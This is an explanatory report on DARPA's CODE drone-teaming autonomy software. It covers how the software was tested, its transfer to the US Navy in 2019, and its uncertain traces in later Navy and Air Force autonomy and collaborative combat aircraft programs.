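# DARPA's CODE drone-teaming software: its transfer to the US Navy and its place in later autonomy programs

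## What CODE had built and tested by early 2019

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was a program run from 2014 to 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. It produced software that lets several unmanned aircraft work as a team under one human commander, even in a "denied environment", where an enemy jams or blocks radio links and satellite navigation. DARPA wanted software that the armed services could add to aircraft they already flew, so CODE had no aircraft of its own. At the end of the program, DARPA passed the software to Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), the Navy body that develops, buys and supports naval aircraft.

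Most drones of that period needed continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, with numerous analysts on the same data link, according to the program's web page, DARPA's *CODE*. If the operators lost contact, the aircraft reverted to its last programmed mission, as DARPA (2019) described it, and nobody could redirect it toward a target or away from a threat that had appeared since.

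DARPA's invitation to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), listed two further weaknesses. Aircraft close to the fighting worked in isolation, relying on distant assets for navigation, targeting and communication even when another aircraft was nearby. Using traditional means to make the existing fleet harder to shoot down would be expensive or impossible. DARPA counted cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft in this document, so it had one-way weapons in mind as well as reusable drones.

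The proposed remedy was "collaborative autonomy", software that lets several unmanned vehicles share data, divide tasks and replan together with little human input. An aircraft with a long-range sensor could locate a target and guide a less capable one toward it. An aircraft that knew its position could help one that had lost its own, and a large enough group could overwhelm a defense by numbers. Jean-Charles Ledé, then the program's manager, compared the idea to wolves hunting in packs with minimal communication. According to DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), the aim was for one person to command six or more aircraft at once.

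### From an order to a flight path

DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) describes a prototype command station. The commander circles a few aircraft on the display and says "This is Group 1", then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area." The software forms the sub-team, splits the search among its members, and reassigns their earlier tasks to aircraft outside the group. Depending on rules set before the mission, it either carries out the plan or waits for approval. Developers were also working on how to show the commander the new plan and how it might set back the other mission objectives.

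From there the work moves onto the aircraft. Each one carries an autonomy engine, the onboard program that turns a mission goal into commands for the autopilot and sensors. The engines exchange data, negotiate who does what, and synchronize their actions. DARPA's *Advanced Aerospace Systems* (2017), a chapter of the agency's yearly budget request, names the leading behaviors under development:

- navigating together without GPS, and flying in formation;
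- reaching a moving target at the same moment from several directions;
- reassigning targets by priority after the team loses an aircraft;
- searching in step with different types of sensor;
- relaying messages for one another, in a terse format for merging sensor data and allocating tasks.

The terse message format matters because drones that need long messages to agree on a plan can no longer plan together once jamming reduces the link's bandwidth.

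Ledé, who had moved to the Air Force Research Laboratory by 2019, called the concept "play-based tactics". The term suggests team sports, where a play is a prepared pattern of moves with a role for each player. The team picks a play that fits the situation and fills in the details. Ledé said users could create new tactics "relatively easily" from one mission to the next. DARPA's announcements do not describe what a CODE play contained or how the software chose among plays.

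DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) says that the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" when the links failed. Unlike older drones, which kept to their programmed missions, a CODE aircraft could change its own part in the plan as targets and threats appeared, while still pursuing the objective with any teammates it could reach.

### What the commander decided and what the aircraft decided

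While the link held, the commander set the objectives, added new ones in flight, and imposed or changed flight restrictions. The aircraft assessed themselves and their surroundings and recommended team actions, which the commander could approve, disapprove or answer with an order to collect more data. In the 2018 tests the commander also authorized engagements of simulated targets, according to DARPA's *Advanced Aerospace Systems* (2019). The software allocated tasks and flew the aircraft. On the test aircraft it controlled direction, altitude, speed and sensors, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018).

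It is much less clear who authorized an attack after the link was lost. DARPA wrote that CODE aircraft would engage targets "under established rules of engagement", and its November 2018 account describes them engaging both pre-planned and "pop-up" targets in scenarios without communications. A commander could approve a known target before takeoff, but not a particular target discovered after communications were lost. DARPA did not say whether the commander had authorized a whole class of targets in advance, perhaps through the pre-set mission rules, or the software determined that a new target fell within the rules.

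*The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) gives the definition of autonomy that the engineers who tested CODE used. Under this definition, an autonomous system always remains subordinate to a human commander, who sets its goals and monitors it "when feasible", but a system counts as autonomous only if, at some point, it must devise and carry out a course of action without human help.

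### Three phases

DARPA planned to pay contractors $14.3 million, $15 million and $25 million for CODE's three phases, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). The agency's budget books show about $98 million for CODE in fiscal years 2016 to 2019 alone, though that figure presumably includes test and government costs as well as contracts.

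Phase 1 took place in simulation, and by its end DARPA had selected about 20 autonomous behaviors across two contractor teams. DARPA then gave Phase 2 contracts to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, with six smaller companies providing supporting technology.

The two teams flew their competing versions at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake, California, in April and May 2017. DARPA's *Advanced Aerospace Systems* (2018) lists two real and four virtual aircraft, and basic functions such as formation flight, navigation without GPS, mission planning and contingency handling. Scheidt and colleagues concluded that Phase 2 had demonstrated the collaborative abilities needed to operate without communications or GPS. Ledé wrote more cautiously that the flights had exceeded their goal of getting the test infrastructure working and showed "promising progress" toward the abilities CODE was meant to develop.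 Ledé's assessment seems safer, given how few real aircraft flew and how basic the tested functions were.

In January 2018 DARPA announced that Raytheon alone would complete the software in Phase 3. That year's flights added joint strikes, jamming, searches with cameras and passive radio receivers, and damage assessment after an attack. The developers also showed that they could plug in modules others had written independently with CODE's published toolkit, which mattered for any later owner of the software. DARPA had scheduled the final demonstration for fiscal 2018 but held it in fiscal 2019.

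### How to jam an aircraft without jamming it

Flying dozens of aircraft against real missiles and jammers would have been costly and dangerous, so DARPA relied on live/virtual/constructive testing, which mixes real aircraft with simulated aircraft, threats and targets. In CODE, the live element was a handful of real drones. The virtual element was simulated drones running the actual CODE software, which the real drones treated as teammates. The constructive element was everything a computer both generated and controlled, such as trucks, tanks and jammers. *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems* (D'Amico and Young, 2018) assigns constructive models to test planning and range safety, and reserves live flight for checking real hardware under controlled outdoor conditions.

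The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the White Force Network, which joined these elements. One part ran on the ground and modeled the whole engagement, and the other ran aboard each real aircraft, between the CODE software and everything else. To simulate radio jamming, the onboard part intercepted each incoming message and blocked it if the aircraft was too close to a simulated jammer.

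Simulating GPS jamming took more care. Once an aircraft came within range of the simulated jammer, the network fed CODE a position that drifted further and further from the true one, while the autopilot kept the real GPS signal for safety. This mismatch would have spoiled the test, because the autopilot would have carried out CODE's commands from a different position than the one they were based on. A filter therefore subtracted the false offset from the commands, so the aircraft flew to the intended point.

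CODE thus lost the information that jamming would have blocked, while every radio and receiver worked normally. In 2017 the GPS jamming model was a simple distance calculation, and the engineers left more realistic physics for later. The Phase 3 design also took a shortcut with simulated targets, which the network would insert after the aircraft's recognition software had processed the camera image. Such a test can show whether a team responds sensibly to a target, but not whether the team would have recognized it.

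At China Lake, a safety switch aboard each aircraft monitored the real control link to the ground. If that link failed for more than a set time, the switch disconnected CODE and proven recovery procedures took over, even though DARPA had designed CODE for prolonged losses of the control link. Published accounts of the later flights do not mention whether the switch remained.

### The Yuma tests

DARPA publicized two rounds of Phase 3 testing at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army range in Arizona. The first, announced in November 2018, was a three-week series of ground and flight tests with up to six live and 24 virtual aircraft. A human commander gave the aircraft their objectives, and they then had to navigate and to search for, locate and engage targets behind a simulated network of air defenses. Scott Wierzbanowski, who had succeeded Ledé as program manager, said the scenarios were harder than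 anything CODE had faced before because they denied both communications and GPS "for extended periods".

The second was the capstone demonstration of February 2019. Six RQ-23 Tigersharks took off one by one, and a team in a small operations center beside the runway tracked them and up to 14 virtual aircraft on a map. Over four runs, the testers switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. DARPA reported that the aircraft carried out their objectives without communications or GPS.

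Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success* gives the number of simulated teammates in February as 24. DARPA had published the same figure for the earlier series, so it may have been carried over by mistake. Both accounts give six real aircraft and four runs.

The Tigershark is a light, cheap, propeller-driven drone that, by the U.S. Army's account, has flown thousands of hours in combat theaters. At Yuma it served as a surrogate, an available stand-in for the aircraft the software is meant for. DARPA said it had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft planned for CODE, and the White Force Network scaled down the simulated threats to match. DARPA added that the surrogate "shows traceability to larger platforms", but published no supporting data. The speed difference matters because aircraft that close on a target ten times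 as fast have a tenth of the time to exchange messages and agree on a plan. CODE flew on jets only later.

The Yuma tests also did not show whether CODE reduces the number of people needed to operate drones. One commander could direct the team of aircraft, as DARPA had promised. But test flights need safety crews, and at China Lake these included a pilot and a sensor operator, the two jobs CODE was supposed to need fewer people for, as well as a test conductor and the contractor's own software operators. The tests were not designed to measure how many people a unit would need to fly six CODE aircraft in service.

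The largest gap in DARPA's releases is in the results. They omit failure rates, the share of targets the teams found, how many virtual aircraft the simulated defenses destroyed, and how often the commander had to step in. The plan for the capstone called for "limited advanced knowledge" of where the opposing side would be and how it would fight, which would have made success more meaningful, but the published account does not include how much the CODE team knew beforehand.

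Four runs were too few to give a reliable failure rate. Scheidt and colleagues argue that such software cannot be tested exhaustively, and that the usual statistical methods also work poorly. The parts of the reasoning system depend on one another, so testers cannot easily vary one at a time. Others in the scene also respond to every action, and a hostile observer can study the software and devise a response that no random sample of tests would include.

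In 2018, D'Amico and Young, engineers close to the program who worked on autonomy testing at the Applied Physics Laboratory, listed the kinds of autonomy they expected in the near term. They expected decision aids, supply vehicles and fully autonomous drones of the smallest class. They did not expect fully autonomous drones in the Pentagon's medium and large classes that soon.

DARPA also planned an independent round of modeling and simulation for 2019 to validate the final versions of the software. Its report on the capstone does not mention the outcome.

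## What the Navy received, what it planned and what followed

In November 2018, DARPA wrote that it would keep developing CODE until the program ended in spring 2019, "followed by full transition of the CODE software repository" to NAVAIR. On March 22, 2019, a month after the last Yuma flights, DARPA wrote that NAVAIR "will take ownership" once DARPA had closed out its role that year. Neither announcement gives a date for the transfer, and NAVAIR's announcements about autonomy flights in 2025 do not mention CODE.

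### The parts of the transfer

DARPA's fiscal 2020 budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), lists what the CODE team still had to finish. The request and the two announcements together show fairly well what NAVAIR already had or was to receive. Much of this was at the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division (NAWCAD), the NAVAIR engineering and test center whose staff worked on CODE.

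| Part | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Final software package | Running the full set of CODE behaviors |
| Units of Portability | Moving CODE to another computer or aircraft piece by piece, through components with standard interfaces |
| Software development kit | Writing new behaviors and connecting them to CODE |
| Simulation environment | Trying out changes before flying them |
| Algorithm repository | Keeping the algorithms tested during development in government hands |
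| NAWCAD laboratory | Running, testing and changing the software on computers with security protocols in place |

DARPA's only stated purpose for the development kit and the simulation environment was "to facilitate technology transfer". A new owner needs such tools to alter the software and check the result. CODE had flown on small propeller aircraft, and a faster aircraft would have a different autopilot and sensors. With the Units of Portability, engineers could in principle replace the components that deal with those and leave the ones that divide up tasks unchanged. Ledé said it was "easy" to move CODE to a crewed aircraft, a drone or a ground vehicle, but DARPA published no figures for how much work a move took.

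NAVAIR may have held much of the software before the formal transfer. In November 2018 DARPA listed a government repository and a laboratory test environment among the program's achievements. Four months later it wrote that NAVAIR had already built a repository of tested algorithms. Both statements probably refer to the same repository, though DARPA did not say so.

It is less clear what happened to the White Force Network, which had simulated the threats and jamming at Yuma. DARPA mentioned it as part of the infrastructure for further development but did not list it by name in the final package. Without it or a substitute, NAVAIR could have run CODE but would have struggled to repeat the Yuma tests.

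### Ownership without a budget

Wierzbanowski called CODE "a government-owned system", and that ownership made it possible to share. Raytheon wrote the final version. If the company had kept control of it, the Navy would have needed Raytheon's permission, and perhaps a new contract, before giving the software to the Army or a competing manufacturer. DARPA did not publish the terms, so it is uncertain whether the government had equally broad rights to the modules that outside developers added.

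The Navy was already distributing its own software this way. According to the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), in fiscal 2018 it gave the builder of the MQ-25 Stingray tanker drone the Navy's Common Control System, which operates different types of drone from one kind of control station.

The transfer of ownership came with no funding. DARPA's budget for CODE was $30.1 million in fiscal 2018 and $11.0 million in fiscal 2019. DARPA requested nothing for fiscal 2020, citing "program completion". One of the armed services would have to pay for any further work.

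The same budget request lists the Air Force, Army and Navy only as "potential transition partners" for CODE. DARPA was more definite about some other projects. It named the Army as the partner for Operational Fires, a ground-launched missile program, and said it had already passed TERN, a drone for smaller ships, to the Office of Naval Research "for continued development". The wording on CODE may have been out of date, since DARPA publicly named NAVAIR in the same month. Even so, the request contains no commitment by any service to fund CODE.

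### What NAVAIR said it would do

Stephen Kracinovich, NAWCAD's director of autonomy strategy, gave the fullest statement of the Navy's plan in DARPA's March 2019 announcement. He said his organization wanted to make its capabilities available to the whole Defense Department and that the laboratory was "not just for the Navy or NAVAIR." If the Army wanted to use the prototype, NAWCAD would supply the software and an open development environment with security protocols already in place. NAWCAD also had people with hands-on knowledge of CODE who could help another organization port it.

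The security arrangements were a substantial part of this offer because they would let a new team start work without first setting up its own protected computers. Wierzbanowski described a similar division of labor, in which DARPA was keeping in touch with NAVAIR and the Air Force Research Laboratory to avoid duplicating each other's work, and the services would "add on what they need".

This plan covered maintaining and sharing CODE, but not putting it into service. DARPA did not identify the faster aircraft that the Tigersharks had stood in for. Three years earlier, DARPA (2016) had reported that it and its contractors had drafted transition plans for "possible future operational systems", again without naming any. Neither DARPA nor Kracinovich named a Navy aircraft that would carry CODE or gave a date for fielding it or completing the transfer. They also did not mention any Army or Air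 Force unit that had taken up the offer.

### Why working prototypes stall

A study of Navy research in the same years helps explain how such a plan could achieve little. Sharif Calfee, a Navy captain, wrote *Delivering Advanced Unmanned Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence for Naval Superiority* (2021) as a fellow at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a policy research institute. It reports on a survey of more than 50 organizations and over 145 experts between September 2017 and January 2019.

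Nearly two-thirds of the organizations were working on navigation control, often without collaborating. Far fewer resources went to "mission autonomy", Calfee's term for software that carries out tasks such as patrolling or tracking, and to testing it. Calfee considered mission autonomy the most important part of an unmanned system and thought the Navy had made the least progress on it and on testing. He blamed the lack of central direction. Laboratories could often choose their own projects, and many chose problems that were easier or that others were already solving.

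In one case, a team had used research funding to build a working mission-autonomy prototype. The Navy did not test it further in simulation or try it on a small vehicle, and abandoned it when the funding ended. The prototype was almost certainly not CODE, because Calfee learned of it from interviews at a Pennsylvania State University laboratory in 2017, when DARPA was still paying for CODE.

The case illustrates a risk that CODE also faced. Research money pays for a prototype up to its demonstration, and then another office must fund the remaining work before it enters service. Testing alone can be very expensive. Calfee cites an estimate that testing critical conventional software costs seven times as much as developing it, and expects the ratio for autonomous software to be at least as high.

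CODE was better placed than the abandoned prototype because it had a designated owner, a laboratory and experienced staff. But DARPA and NAVAIR had not announced an aircraft program that would use it, and such a program would normally pay for integration and testing.

As a remedy, Calfee proposed a single Navy office for autonomy with authority over funding, modeled on the organizations that had developed the Navy's nuclear reactors and the Aegis weapon system. His evidence calls for some caution because he was arguing for that proposal, and the interviews behind the abandoned prototype were confidential. He also mentions that DARPA did hand over the unmanned ship Sea Hunter to the Office of Naval Research. His study gives a plausible reason why CODE might have stalled, but no evidence that it did.

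### ARCANE

ARCANE (Architecture and Capabilities for Autonomy in Naval Enterprise) is the most natural place to look for CODE inside NAVAIR. It is a shared software architecture for crewed and unmanned naval aircraft. Its aims are similar to CODE's, as it is meant to make cooperation between platforms easier and reduce the work of human operators. ARCANE belongs to PMA-281, the Strike Planning and Execution Systems program office, which leads much of NAVAIR's later autonomy work.

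The Navy requested $1.6 million in fiscal 2024 procurement funding for ARCANE and forecast $5.6 million to $5.8 million for each of the next four years, according to HigherGov's budget-tracking page *Architect & Cap for Autonomy in Nav Enter (AR*. The money was for software production, licenses, computers and data-center services. The budget listed no procurement money for ARCANE in earlier years, though the Navy may have paid for research from other accounts.

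The budget description traces ARCANE to the Common Control System and does not mention CODE. The Navy established that system in July 2011, before CODE began. The system's software lets an operator fly a drone, plan its mission and control its sensors from a control station, whereas CODE runs on the aircraft.

CODE and the Common Control System do overlap in one respect, because the U.S. Navy planned for a third version of the system to control several different unmanned vehicles at once. In March 2019, the month DARPA announced the handover, the Navy requested $1.9 million for initial studies of that version. It did not mention CODE or DARPA in its description of the plans. Raytheon developed both the first version of the Common Control System and the final CODE software, but this is weak evidence that the two share software.

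Neither budget entry connects ARCANE with CODE. This does not rule out reuse of CODE software in ARCANE, because a budget summary need not list where each component came from.

A more suggestive link is a November 2, 2023 flight of the MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone made by General Atomics' affiliate GA-ASI. GA-ASI (2024) reported that the Avenger flew with software from the company itself, Scientific Systems Company and the ARCANE team. ARCANE contributed a "cooperative weave", a formation technique for improving survivability. A real Avenger led and a simulated one followed, so the flight did not test whether two real jets could weave safely around each other. GA-ASI did not publish any measurement of the maneuver's effect on survival.

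These behaviors ran on an "autonomy core" that coordinated them. In some passages GA-ASI calls this its own core, and in others a "government-furnished" core that the company had enhanced. CODE would fit the second description, and General Atomics had earlier flown CODE on Avengers. The company also wrote that the pilot could activate behaviors "like play calls", which resembles Ledé's "play-based tactics". But it did not name CODE, and other government software could fit the description equally well, so reuse of CODE is possible but not documented in the published evidence. If the core descended from CODE, the Navy's weave would be the sort of addition that Wierzbanowski had expected the services to make.

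### Commercial software on target drones

For its next series of flights, PMA-281 chose commercial autonomy software. In August 2024 the Navy selected Shield AI through a competition to put the company's Hivemind software on the BQM-177A, according to NAVAIR's *Navy partners with Shield AI to enhance autonomy in naval aviation*. The BQM-177A is a jet-powered target that imitates subsonic anti-ship cruise missiles. It is cheap to buy and fly, so engineers could revise the software often and test each revision in flight.

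The first demonstration, on August 5, 2025, dealt mainly with flight control. According to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A target*, one aircraft flew with software that turns high-level mission commands into flight-control inputs, and a second flew with additional autonomous behaviors. NAVAIR wanted to use better maneuvering to make the BQM-177A a more realistic target for training ships' crews, and to use the same flights to help the Navy learn how to plan missions for crewed and unmanned aircraft together.

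The second demonstration, on December 11, 2025, was closer to what CODE had done. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes how a virtual F/A-18 fighter directed two real BQM-177As as they defended assigned patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft. The test used interfaces from the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for autonomy software. NAVAIR presented it as a step toward collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), unmanned combat jets that would fight alongside crewed fighters.

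Like the Yuma tests, this one mixed real and simulated aircraft and used a cheap stand-in for the intended platform. NAVAIR's account, unlike DARPA's accounts of Yuma, does not describe jamming of radio links or GPS.

None of the three announcements mentions CODE. Veronica Wesson, who leads special projects at PMA-281, said this was "the first time we're flying a fully autonomous aircraft" on a mission beyond the operator's visual range. If "we" meant all of NAVAIR, her remark would imply that NAVAIR had not flown CODE on such a mission in the six years since it was due to take ownership, but she may have meant only her own office or this project.

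NAVAIR also did not explain why it bought Hivemind when it was supposed to own software for a similar purpose. CODE may have needed too much work after several years, or NAVAIR may have preferred a product that a company would maintain and improve. It may also have wanted to try several suppliers.

### The Tigershark returns

On March 20, 2026, two RQ-23A TigerSharks flew together at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. Their software came from Autonodyne, a Boston company, under a contract with NAVAIR. CODE had flown on the same type of aircraft at Yuma, but that does not by itself show that the 2026 flight continued the program.

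The public account also comes from Autonodyne, which published it in a press release on Business Wire that other websites reposted. According to Autonodyne (2026), the aircraft flew autonomously from launch until they reached the recovery area, and circled in opposite directions on a two-aircraft combat air patrol. The company says one of its programs let the aircraft share information and another ran the safety checks on board.

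Autonodyne wrote that the flights used "a government-owned autonomy architecture" and that the contract would give NAVAIR more aircraft compatible with A-GRA, along with a lasting, inexpensive testbed. The quoted phrase more likely refers to A-GRA than to CODE, which was also government-owned but which the company did not mention. Autonodyne did not report how many attempts failed or how often the operators intervened, so the announcement gives little basis for comparing its software with CODE.

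### Planning the mission beforehand

In June 2025 NAWCAD demonstrated Optimized Cross Domain Swarm Sensing, a program the U.S. Navy describes as new. Unlike CODE, it is a decision aid for people planning drone missions. It runs thousands of simulations to find the best combination and arrangement of drones and sensors for a mission at sea.

PMA-281's Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning and Debrief project, or CAMP, also covers what people decide before takeoff and review afterward. The project aims to hold a demonstration during a 2026 fleet exercise, according to Seapower's *GA-ASI Selected by U.S. Navy PMA-281 for Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning* (2026), a reprint of a General Atomics announcement of April 20. General Atomics would extend the Navy's existing planning software so that users could assign behaviors to an unmanned aircraft, configure its rules of engagement and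 set "AI decision thresholds".

Those settings bear on who authorizes an attack on a newly discovered target after the link fails, a question DARPA left open about CODE. A planner could, for example, set in advance which targets an aircraft may engage and the level of certainty its software must reach. General Atomics did not say what the thresholds would control, or whether an aircraft could attack without a person's approval during the mission.

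The demonstration aircraft is again the MQ-20 Avenger, this time with autonomy software that General Atomics calls the "Government Reference Implementation". The company did not say where the software came from or mention CODE. It also planned to use three communications systems, including Starlink satellites, to keep the aircraft under command, whereas CODE had to cope with losing such links altogether.

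### The Navy's own combat drones

The Navy has only recently begun to define the aircraft that could use this work. In September 2025 it hired Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman to develop concepts for carrier-based CCA (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy CCA Plans Will Not Wait For F/A-XX Next Generation Fighter*).

PMA-228, NAVAIR's Future Advanced Capability office, followed with a request for information to industry on August 31, 2026. According to Gossrow (2026), in *U.S. Navy RFI Details Plans for Carrier Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, the aircraft should carry up to four 2,500-pound-class weapons, take up roughly as much room as a Super Hornet fighter, work with the Navy's existing command-and-control systems, and cooperate with crewed and unmanned aircraft. The Navy would accept a design without internal weapons bays, which Gossrow reads as a willingness to give up some stealth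 for a lower price. Ryan (2026), in *Navy Seeks Carrier-Based Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, adds that the request calls for two prototypes that can handle catapult launches and arrested landings.

The Navy also wants surrogate CCA so that it can learn to operate such aircraft while it develops its own, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Looking To Field ‘Surrogate’ CCAs As Program Begins*. On November 19, 2026, William Toti, then performing the duties of Under Secretary of the Navy, told a Senate committee that the Navy's CCA programs were "still nascent" and that the Air Force had been leading. He thought the Navy could start using such drones with its F-35 fighters before its next fighter, the F/A-XX, arrived.

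None of these accounts ties the Navy's CCA program to CODE, and they mostly cover the aircraft rather than its control software. Trevithick reports that the Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps have formally agreed to use the same or compatible control architectures, so that each service's crewed aircraft could direct the others' drones. The Navy's choice of software will therefore depend partly on standards it shares with the Air Force.

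## From the CODE engine to software standards for collaborative combat aircraft

In the clearest documented reuse of CODE, General Atomics flew the software on its jet-powered Avenger on October 28, 2020. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020), CODE maneuvered the Avenger for over two hours "without traditional pilot input" while coordinating with five virtual teammates to search for other aircraft.

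The company called the software "government-supplied" but did not name the office that supplied it. NAVAIR is the most likely source. The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission* reports that the Navy managed CODE at the time and that NAVAIR took full ownership later in 2019, after the last Yuma tests.

### How the Avenger carried CODE

The operator set the objectives of the search on a small commercial computer running the government's software. General Atomics wrote two "adapter" programs, one for the ground and one for the air, to carry those objectives to the aircraft. The adapters used the message format of Link 16, a data link already common on military aircraft. The messages traveled over the Tactical Targeting Network Technology (TTNT) radio network, a mesh in which aircraft can connect directly to one another. On board, the CODE engine coordinated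 the search and sent the Avenger's share to the autopilot as maneuvers.

The autopilot remained a separate system. General Atomics said the flight had demonstrated, among other things, this separation of flight-critical from mission-critical systems. The separation lets engineers change the mission software without rewriting the software that flies the aircraft.

General Atomics also added behaviors to CODE so that up to six aircraft could coordinate an air-to-air search. This is the best public evidence that the transfer to the Navy worked as DARPA intended, because an outside company took the government's copy, moved it to a faster aircraft and extended it.

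The flight was a weaker test of CODE's original purpose. General Atomics did not report any radio or GPS jamming, and because only one aircraft was real, no two jets had to coordinate in the air. The company also did not publish speeds or message delays, which could have shown whether a CODE team can agree on a plan quickly enough at jet speed.

### Skyborg

David Alexander, the company's president, said the Avenger had served as a "flight surrogate for the Skyborg capability set". Skyborg was an Air Force program to develop software for teams of autonomous aircraft, including low-cost combat drones. In 2019, the Air Force made it one of its first three Vanguard programs, which were priority projects for moving research into service faster. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg*, the software had to be portable between aircraft and open to new applications, much like CODE.

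A company hoping to supply such drones needed another aircraft to fly in the meantime. General Atomics already had its Avenger flying, and it was much closer to a combat jet than the Tigersharks at Yuma.

Using CODE on a Skyborg stand-in does not show that the Air Force used CODE in Skyborg. The laboratory writes that Skyborg built on research from across the Defense Department to create an "autonomy core architecture", but it does not name CODE among the sources. The programs did have a personal link through Ledé, CODE's former manager, who had moved to the laboratory. In October 2021 Skyborg's own software flew two real Avengers, which communicated to coordinate their flight, followed navigation commands and stayed inside set boundaries. The Avenger had now carried two government autonomy systems within a year, which makes the company's later descriptions harder to interpret.

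### From making decisions to connecting other software

In 2022, General Atomics used software other than CODE for more of the decisions. On January 28, a real Avenger and five simulated ones searched an area using CODE and a simulated network of infrared sensors, which find aircraft by their heat. When a simulated adversary entered the area, a machine-learning algorithm selected which Avenger would leave the search to follow it, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Pairs Avenger with Virtual UAS to Demo Autonomous Search and Follow* (2022).

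On September 12, 2022, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error guided by a score for how well it does, flew the Avenger for close to 30 minutes. The agent's task was to chase or avoid other aircraft, and it changed the flight path as a real Lockheed Martin infrared sensor supplied new tracks.

On this flight, the CODE engine and Open Mission Systems (OMS) let the agent and the sensor communicate, according to General Atomics' *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* (2022). OMS is a government standard for the messages that sensors, computers and software exchange on an aircraft. The shared format lets engineers add a sensor without building a special connection to every program that uses its data.

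In 2020, CODE itself coordinated the search. By September 2022, the trained agent chose the path, using information that CODE helped supply. General Atomics did not say whether CODE also translated the agent's choices into commands for the autopilot.

Two more sets of flights followed that year. On November 17 an Avenger shared infrared observations with a business jet standing in for a fighter, while two crewed F-5 fighters carried the same type of sensor, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Flies Autonomous Collaboration Using Avenger UAS* (2022). On December 14 the company flew three kinds of trained agent. One steered the real Avenger around threats, another controlled a real and a virtual Avenger as they chased a target together, and a third used sensor information to choose between courses of action. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Flies Multiple Missions Using Artificially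 Intelligent Pilots* (2023), the company used CODE and OMS to connect these agents to the simulation.

General Atomics paid for the September, November and December flights from its own research budget. The flights show that a manufacturer found CODE useful three years after DARPA finished with it, but they don't show that the Air Force or Navy had decided to adopt it.

### When CODE's name disappeared

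The December 2022 flights are the latest for which General Atomics is known to have mentioned CODE by name. After that, the company changed its name for the government software on the Avenger several times.

| Flight | General Atomics' term |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | "CODE autonomy engine" |
| January to December 2022 | "government-furnished" CODE autonomy engine |
| July 2023 | "government-furnished autonomy core engine" |
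| November 2023 | "government-furnished autonomy core" |
| February 2025 | "government reference autonomy stack" |
| February 2026 | government "Autonomy Start Kit" |

The wording of General Atomics' *GA-ASI Advances Ecosystem for Autonomously Operational UCAV* (2023) gives some reason to think that the 2023 "core" was CODE. It repeats almost exactly a sentence from the January 2023 announcement of the December flights, including the part about connecting the trained agents to the simulation. The main change is that "autonomy core engine" replaces CODE's name.

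But companies often reuse text from old press releases, and General Atomics may have changed the name because it had changed the software. In its November 2022 announcement, the company said that CODE and OMS enabled communication between "the autonomy core" and the infrared sensor. Read literally, this means that CODE was separate from the core, though the company may have used two names for one program. If they were separate, Skyborg's software is an obvious candidate for the core, as it was government-owned, had a "core" and had already flown on Avengers.

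Whatever its origin, the core used in 2023 hosted other companies' software. That July, algorithms from Scientific Systems Company calculated the paths, and the core translated them into routes the aircraft could fly. Defense and Munitions' *Scientific Systems demonstrates autonomous teaming behaviors using Avenger unmanned combat air vehicle* reports that the company's software had previously run on five real and 25 virtual aircraft in DARPA and other Pentagon programs. The article does not name the programs, so it is unclear whether CODE was one of them. CODE's tests at Yuma also reached a total of 30 aircraft, but six of those were real.

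The Navy's ARCANE team contributed to the November 2023 flight, and GA-ASI published its account of the flight with a NAVAIR public-release number. The number is another ambiguous clue, because NAVAIR owned CODE but would have had reason to review the text for ARCANE's contribution alone.

Evidence from 2025 suggests Air Force involvement. At an Air Force test event in February, the Avenger flew the "reference autonomy stack" on a mission focused on air-to-air engagements. In *GA-ASI Flies Government Reference Autonomy Stack at Orange Flag 25-1* (2025), General Atomics thanked the Air Force's 309th Software Engineering Group for its support. The company also switched between autonomy systems in flight, using a satellite link and a product from Shield AI.

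A year later, an F-22 pilot directed an Avenger through patrols and simulated engagements in a test involving "government reference autonomy software", according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). On February 24, 2026, the Avenger flew with the government's starter kit and General Atomics' own TacACE software, which the company describes as "built with and aligned with" the kit. The task that day was to estimate the range of airborne targets from infrared data without radar, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026).

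No known public document shows that the core, the reference stack or the starter kit contains software from CODE. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* traces the software effort for collaborative combat aircraft to Skyborg and a DARPA air-combat program, not to CODE. OMS is much easier to trace. The Air Force absorbed it into a newer standard for mission systems, the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture, as ExecutiveGov reports.

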